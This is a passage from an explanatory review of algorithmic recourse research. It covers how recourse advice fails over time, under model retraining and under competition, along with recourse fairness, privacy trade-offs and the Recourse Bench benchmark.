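Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, cite the survey as an overview of counterfactual explanations and as a source on the properties they can have. Their table of methods has columns similar to the survey's, covering the type of classifier, the access needed, the search technique and properties such as actionability and plausibility. But their basic formula minimises the "cost" of moving between two profiles, which Karimi and colleagues would call distance.

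Papers from 2026 still cite the survey, including the one by Plečko and colleagues and *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), but its distinctions are less widely accepted. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe both adversarial attacks and algorithmic recourse as ways to change an outcome by altering the input as little as possible. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is similar, but an attack is meant to go unnoticed, whereas an explanation has to be understood. A recommendation also depends on causes that an attacker can ignore.

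The closest alternative to the survey, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), came out in the same month, October 2020. An early version compares 39 papers using a list of desirable properties. Much of the list matches the survey's: a suggestion should change the decision, be actionable, alter few features and resemble real data. The list also includes causality and whether a method can produce answers for new people without repeating the whole search.

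In Verma and colleagues' example, Alice asks the same two questions as the engineer. "Your credit score was too low" answers why the bank refused her, and a counterfactual explanation tells her what to do. The MACE paper had divided the answers in much the same way a year earlier. The survey instead uses the counterfactual explanation to answer the "why" question.

Verma and colleagues think the difference between counterfactual explanations and recourse has blurred, because newer explanation methods consider actionability. They also write that a counterfactual guarantees the desired outcome as long as the classifier stays the same. That guarantee fails when changing one feature changes another, as with the earlier applicant whose spending rose with her income. Verma and colleagues list causality as one desirable property among several, but for Karimi and colleagues it determines whether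 something counts as a recommendation.

The review by Verma and colleagues is a more direct introduction to counterfactual explanations, while the survey is better on why following such an explanation may fail. Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues (2024) published an updated journal version of the review in *ACM Computing Surveys* in December 2024, two years after the survey appeared there, and added "Algorithmic Recourses" to the title.

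## What has become of the open problems the survey named?

Karimi and colleagues close their survey by listing what recourse researchers usually assume. These assumptions are that the world is known and does not change, the classifier is fixed, nothing happens except what the person seeking recourse does, everyone reports their features truthfully, and the bank and the applicant agree on what to minimise. If any of them is false, the engineer could follow her recommendation exactly and still not get the mortgage. Missing causal knowledge is one way this can happen, and researchers have since studied many of the others the survey names.

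### Advice that goes out of date

Many recourse actions take years. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of Alice, who can get a loan if she first gets a degree. By the time she graduates, prices, interest rates and the value of a degree may all have changed. To study this, they use a causal model in which a person's features depend partly on their earlier values and may follow a trend. They keep the classifier fixed, so any failure of the recourse comes from changes in the world.

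They prove that nobody can exactly predict Alice's future profile after she acts, unless the unobserved factors in the model never vary. Advice based on people similar to her does better, and it remains the best available as long as the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and variability stay the same over time. A trend such as inflation breaks that condition.

A safety margin helps only for a while. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short of approval, and the bank recommends an action worth 15 points to be safe. If a trend lowers her score by 2 points a year, the action still works after two years, but not after three, when she needs 16 points. A wider margin delays the failure but takes more effort. Asking for new advice may not help either, because following it also takes time.

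De Toni and colleagues propose forecasting the range of profiles the person might have on the date she finishes, then choosing an action that works across that range. In their simulations, this worked better than existing methods when there were trends. The method needs a good forecast, which is hard to get for an action as long as a four-year degree.

A bank could also honour its old terms. Karimi and colleagues describe a recommendation as, in a sense, a "binding contract" to provide something once the person meets certain conditions. Under such a contract, the bank rather than the applicant would bear the risk of change.

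### Advice that changes the model

Banks retrain their models, and the new data include people who followed the old advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaming, such as opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, from actions that make someone more likely to repay. Gaming makes the prediction more favorable but does not change the person's ability to repay.

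An example based on their equations shows why this matters. Suppose a lender uses one feature, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and people's true repayment score is half the feature's value. The lender's model therefore multiplies the feature by 0.5. People do more to raise the feature when the model gives it more weight, and here everyone raises it by an amount equal to the weight, 0.5.

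If the feature causes repayment, true scores rise in step with it, and retraining gives a weight of 0.5 again. If people were only gaming the model, their true scores stay the same, and retraining by least squares (with no constant term, as in the paper's models) gives 0.4. People respond to the new weight by raising the feature less, so the next weight is 0.431, then 0.422, and the weight eventually settles near 0.424. With a pass mark of 0.5, the original model required a feature value of 1 and the final model requires 1.18, so someone who aimed for 1 fails.

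A model is performatively stable if it stays the same when the lender retrains it on people's responses. Avasarala and colleagues searched for such models by retraining repeatedly and by adjusting the weights in small steps. They tested both methods on simulated loan data with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Models that accounted for people's responses predicted better than a model that did not, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly.

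On the simulated data, however, full retraining never converged when responses were strong. The convergence proof covers only responses hundreds of millions of times weaker than those.

The paper also concludes that causal recourse reduces gaming. The argument is sound in principle, since a lender that knows which features cause repayment can avoid rewarding the rest. But the experiments measure prediction error, not the amount of gaming. In the Taiwan data, the "true" outcome is the output of a regression on the same features, so there is no independent record of whether changing a feature would make anyone more likely to repay. The method also needs more causal knowledge than the survey's formula for recommendations, which requires knowing how features affect one another but not how they affect repayment.

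### When other people follow advice too

The survey's examples of recourse involving more than one person are mostly cooperative. A family may choose treatment for a patient who can't, or activists may win a change in the law that no individual could have achieved. Karimi and colleagues also suggested treating recourse as a game between several parties, an approach they considered underexplored. Later work on this problem studies competition.

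*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with four people applying for two places, where the cut-off is a score of 0.51. The two rejected applicants raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply, along with two newcomers. One newcomer scores higher, so only one of the two reapplicants gets in, although both did what the system recommended.

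Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, measured how competition for limited places affects recourse, using four real and two synthetic datasets. The scoring model stayed the same, but the cut-off moved so that a set share of people, normally 40%, got a place. When every refused applicant who could reach the old cut-off did so, their acceptance rate was barely higher than if nobody had acted, despite the real effort they had made.

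Aiming above the old cut-off works better. In one test on Californian income data, Jabbari set each applicant an individual target, and 51.4% of those originally refused got a place, with an average effort of 1.11 (the limit was 1.5 per person). With a single higher target for everyone, the acceptance rate was about the same and the average effort was 0.61.

None of this creates more places. With 100 applicants and 40 places, at most 40 of the 60 refused applicants can succeed, and that many can succeed only if everyone originally accepted loses their place. A bank could therefore honour its old terms for one refused applicant, but not for all 60.

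Jabbari's method therefore also selects whom to advise. In one synthetic test, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised the average cost from 0.148 to 0.223 but the acceptance rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Withholding advice spares people wasted effort but leaves them without an answer to the engineer's second question.

Ceccon and colleagues try to keep advice valid for a set number of application rounds, so that people have time to act on it. One part of their system learns which score to recommend, and another finds a way to reach it. The system is rewarded when people who followed its advice are accepted, and also when many people manage to follow it. The second reward stops it from setting impossible targets. The simulation includes people who give up, delay or only partly succeed. They report a better balance between reliable and achievable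 advice than existing methods, but their simulated features have no causal effects on one another.

When there are several lenders, some refused applicants can apply to another. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, matched 200 refused applicants to 15 decision-makers with 200 places between them. They calculated what each applicant would have to do to satisfy each decision-maker, and assigned a benefit that falls exponentially as the effort required rises. If places were unlimited, each applicant would go to the decision-maker they could satisfy most easily.

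With limited places, the best matching achieved 84% of that ideal total on credit data and 83% on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. Moving places to the most sought-after decision-makers raised both figures to 100%, and a compromise that penalised moving places reached 95% and 93%. These percentages depend on how steeply the benefit falls as cost rises. The scheme also needs a central planner, which competing banks seem unlikely to accept. It would be better suited to allocating kindergarten places or social housing, which the survey mentions as future applications of recourse.

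### Fair decisions, unfair recourse

Researchers had used recourse to check whether classifiers were fair before the survey. Ustun and colleagues, for instance, compared similar men and women whom a model had refused, to see whether one group needed more effort to get the decision reversed. Karimi and colleagues use an example with two groups to argue that fair decisions and fair recourse are separate matters.

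Each person has a score, and the classifier approves anyone above 0. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, so the classifier approves half of each group and satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. But one group's scores are more spread out. The survey gives the spreads as 1 and 10 but does not specify whether these are variances or standard deviations.

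Refused people in the second group are much further from approval than those in the first. The average distance is the standard deviation times √(2/π) (about 0.8), which gives 0.80 for the first group. For the second, it gives 2.52 if 10 is the variance and 7.98 if 10 is the standard deviation.

This example shows that recourse can be unfair even when the classifier satisfies demographic parity, so an auditor who finds a gap in recourse has not shown that the classifier violates demographic parity. Karimi and colleagues present it as a case where unfair recourse is evidence of unfair classification but the contrapositive fails. That can't be right, because "if recourse is unfair, the classifier is unfair" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the classifier is fair, recourse is fair", and the example refutes both. The survey's main conclusion, that fair recourse needs its own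 definition, still holds.

Such a definition needs a measure of effort. If we count percentiles within each person's own group, refused people in both groups are on average 25 percentiles short, and the gap disappears. If we count points on the score, closing the gap by changing the second group's cut-off is impractical. Even if we take 10 as the variance, the classifier would have to approve all but about one in 4,000 of the second group to bring its average distance down to 0.80. The survey cites a method by Gupta and others that instead trains the classifier to equalise average distances between groups. The survey also suggests equalising cost.

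Later work examines who bears the burden when places are limited. In one of Jabbari's tests on income data, 84% of the refused men who could have reached the old cut-off received advice from the method, but only 67% of the women in the same position did. Compared with a scenario in which nobody acted, the acceptance rate rose by 23 percentage points for refused men and 11 for refused women. The method minimises total cost and maximises total acceptances, with no requirement for equal treatment.

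Khotanlou and colleagues changed their matching objective to give the most weight to gains for the worst-off applicants. On the COMPAS data, this reduced the total benefit by 3.4% and doubled the smallest benefit anyone received, from about 0.06 to 0.12. Because benefit falls exponentially with cost, the highest cost anyone faced fell by only about a quarter.

### Privacy against honesty

An explanation given to one person can reveal decisions about others. Suppose a lender looks only at income and tells an applicant earning $40,000 that the nearest approved income is $45,000. If any closer income were approved, the lender would have named it instead. The applicant now knows that the lender refuses everyone who earns between $35,000 and $45,000, including a friend who earns $42,000.

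With more features, the same reasoning applies to every profile in a ball around the applicant's. Someone who collected enough explanations could fill the refused region with such balls and so reconstruct the classifier. Karimi and colleagues also cite a simpler attack from 2020, in which Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used few queries to train a close copy of a model on profiles and their explanations.

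The applicant can infer the friend's result only if the explanation is the nearest one and the applicant knows how the lender measures distance. MACE, the solver-based method described earlier, finds explanations close enough to the minimum distance for this inference to work. Many heuristic methods don't guarantee this, so their explanations reveal less.

Karimi and colleagues worry that both applicants and organisations may be dishonest. Applicants who learn how a model works may exaggerate the features they report. An organisation with several valid explanations to choose from may pick the most socially acceptable one and leave out one that would embarrass it. They suggest random audits by a regulator, or a rule that organisations must offer a minimum number of different explanations.

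That rule would make the privacy problem worse. Suppose the lender also runs a subsidised scheme and approves incomes up to $30,000 as well as those from $45,000. The first explanation still reveals only that the lender refuses incomes between $35,000 and $45,000. If the lender must also give the nearest approved income in the other direction, the applicant learns that it refuses everyone between $30,000 and $45,000. Karimi and colleagues leave this as an open problem. Ceccon and colleagues point to another conflict between keeping advice valid and respecting people's right to have their data deleted, which Pawelczyk and others described in 2023. If the organisation retrains its model without the deleted data, its earlier advice may stop working.

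### A common test

The survey proposed an online contest in which researchers would run their methods on the same classifier and data, using an agreed measure of distance or cost. A shared code library, CARLA, came first. Pawelczyk and others released it in 2021 for tabular data. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) credit CARLA as a pioneer but object that its design makes it hard to add new metrics and model types. CARLA also has no systematic check that its versions of the methods reproduce their published results.

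Recourse Bench, which Karimi's group at the University of Waterloo released in June 2026, comes closest so far to what the survey asked for. It covers 27 methods, four datasets and four types of model, in about 200 compatible combinations. Each test uses up to 50 people whom the model refused. The table gives results for seven methods on the COMPAS data. Success is the percentage of people for whom the method found a profile the model approves, and time is the total for all cases in a test.

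| Method | Success, linear model (%) | Success, neural network (%) | Features changed, neural network | Time, neural network (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 100 | 74 | 1.0 | 40.2 |
| ArgEnsemble | 100 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| DiCE | 100 | 100 | 1.2 | 255.2 |
| ROAR | 100 | 88 | 7.0 | 27.7 |
| PROBE | 100 | 68 | 2.1 | 675.2 |
| CFVAE | 100 | 38 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| LARR | 100 | 0 | – | 0.6 |

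All seven methods succeed every time on the linear model, but five of them do worse on the neural network. A researcher who tested only on linear models would miss this. The paper's discussion gives the running time of Wachter and colleagues' method as under a second, which is true only for the linear model. On the neural network it took 40 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds per person if the test used all 50.

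ROAR changed all seven features of the encoded COMPAS data, including age group, race and sex, which Ahmed and colleagues themselves list as immutable. Some of the changes may be tiny, but ROAR's success rate still counts profiles that nobody could reach.

ROAR, PROBE and LARR are meant to give advice that still works after the model changes. Ahmed and colleagues tested them and four similar methods by computing advice on one German credit dataset and checking it against a model trained on another. For neural networks, the share of advice that still worked ranged from 34% for PROBE to 100% for LARR, though LARR failed for everyone on the COMPAS neural network. The tests mostly used the settings from the original papers, so some methods might improve with tuning.

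They also checked each method against its published claims. They had the original code and data for 18 of the 27 methods. For CFVAE, all 32 figures they compared came within 15% of the published values, but for ROAR only 36 of 72 did.

The benchmark measures how far a profile moves, how many features change and how closely the result resembles real data, but not effort. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment often needs human participants. The survey had warned that testing recourse on people may be hard to do ethically, given what is at stake for them.

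The list of methods also leaves out MINT and Probabilistic Recourse, two causal methods that Karimi helped to develop. CFVAE is designed to respect some causal constraints, but the framework can't yet work with a structural causal model. It can therefore check whether a classifier approves a profile, but not whether a person's actions would produce that profile. The survey considered the lack of a benchmark a bigger problem for recommendations than for explanations, and Recourse Bench can't yet benchmark recommendations. Ahmed and colleagues plan to add causal methods later.
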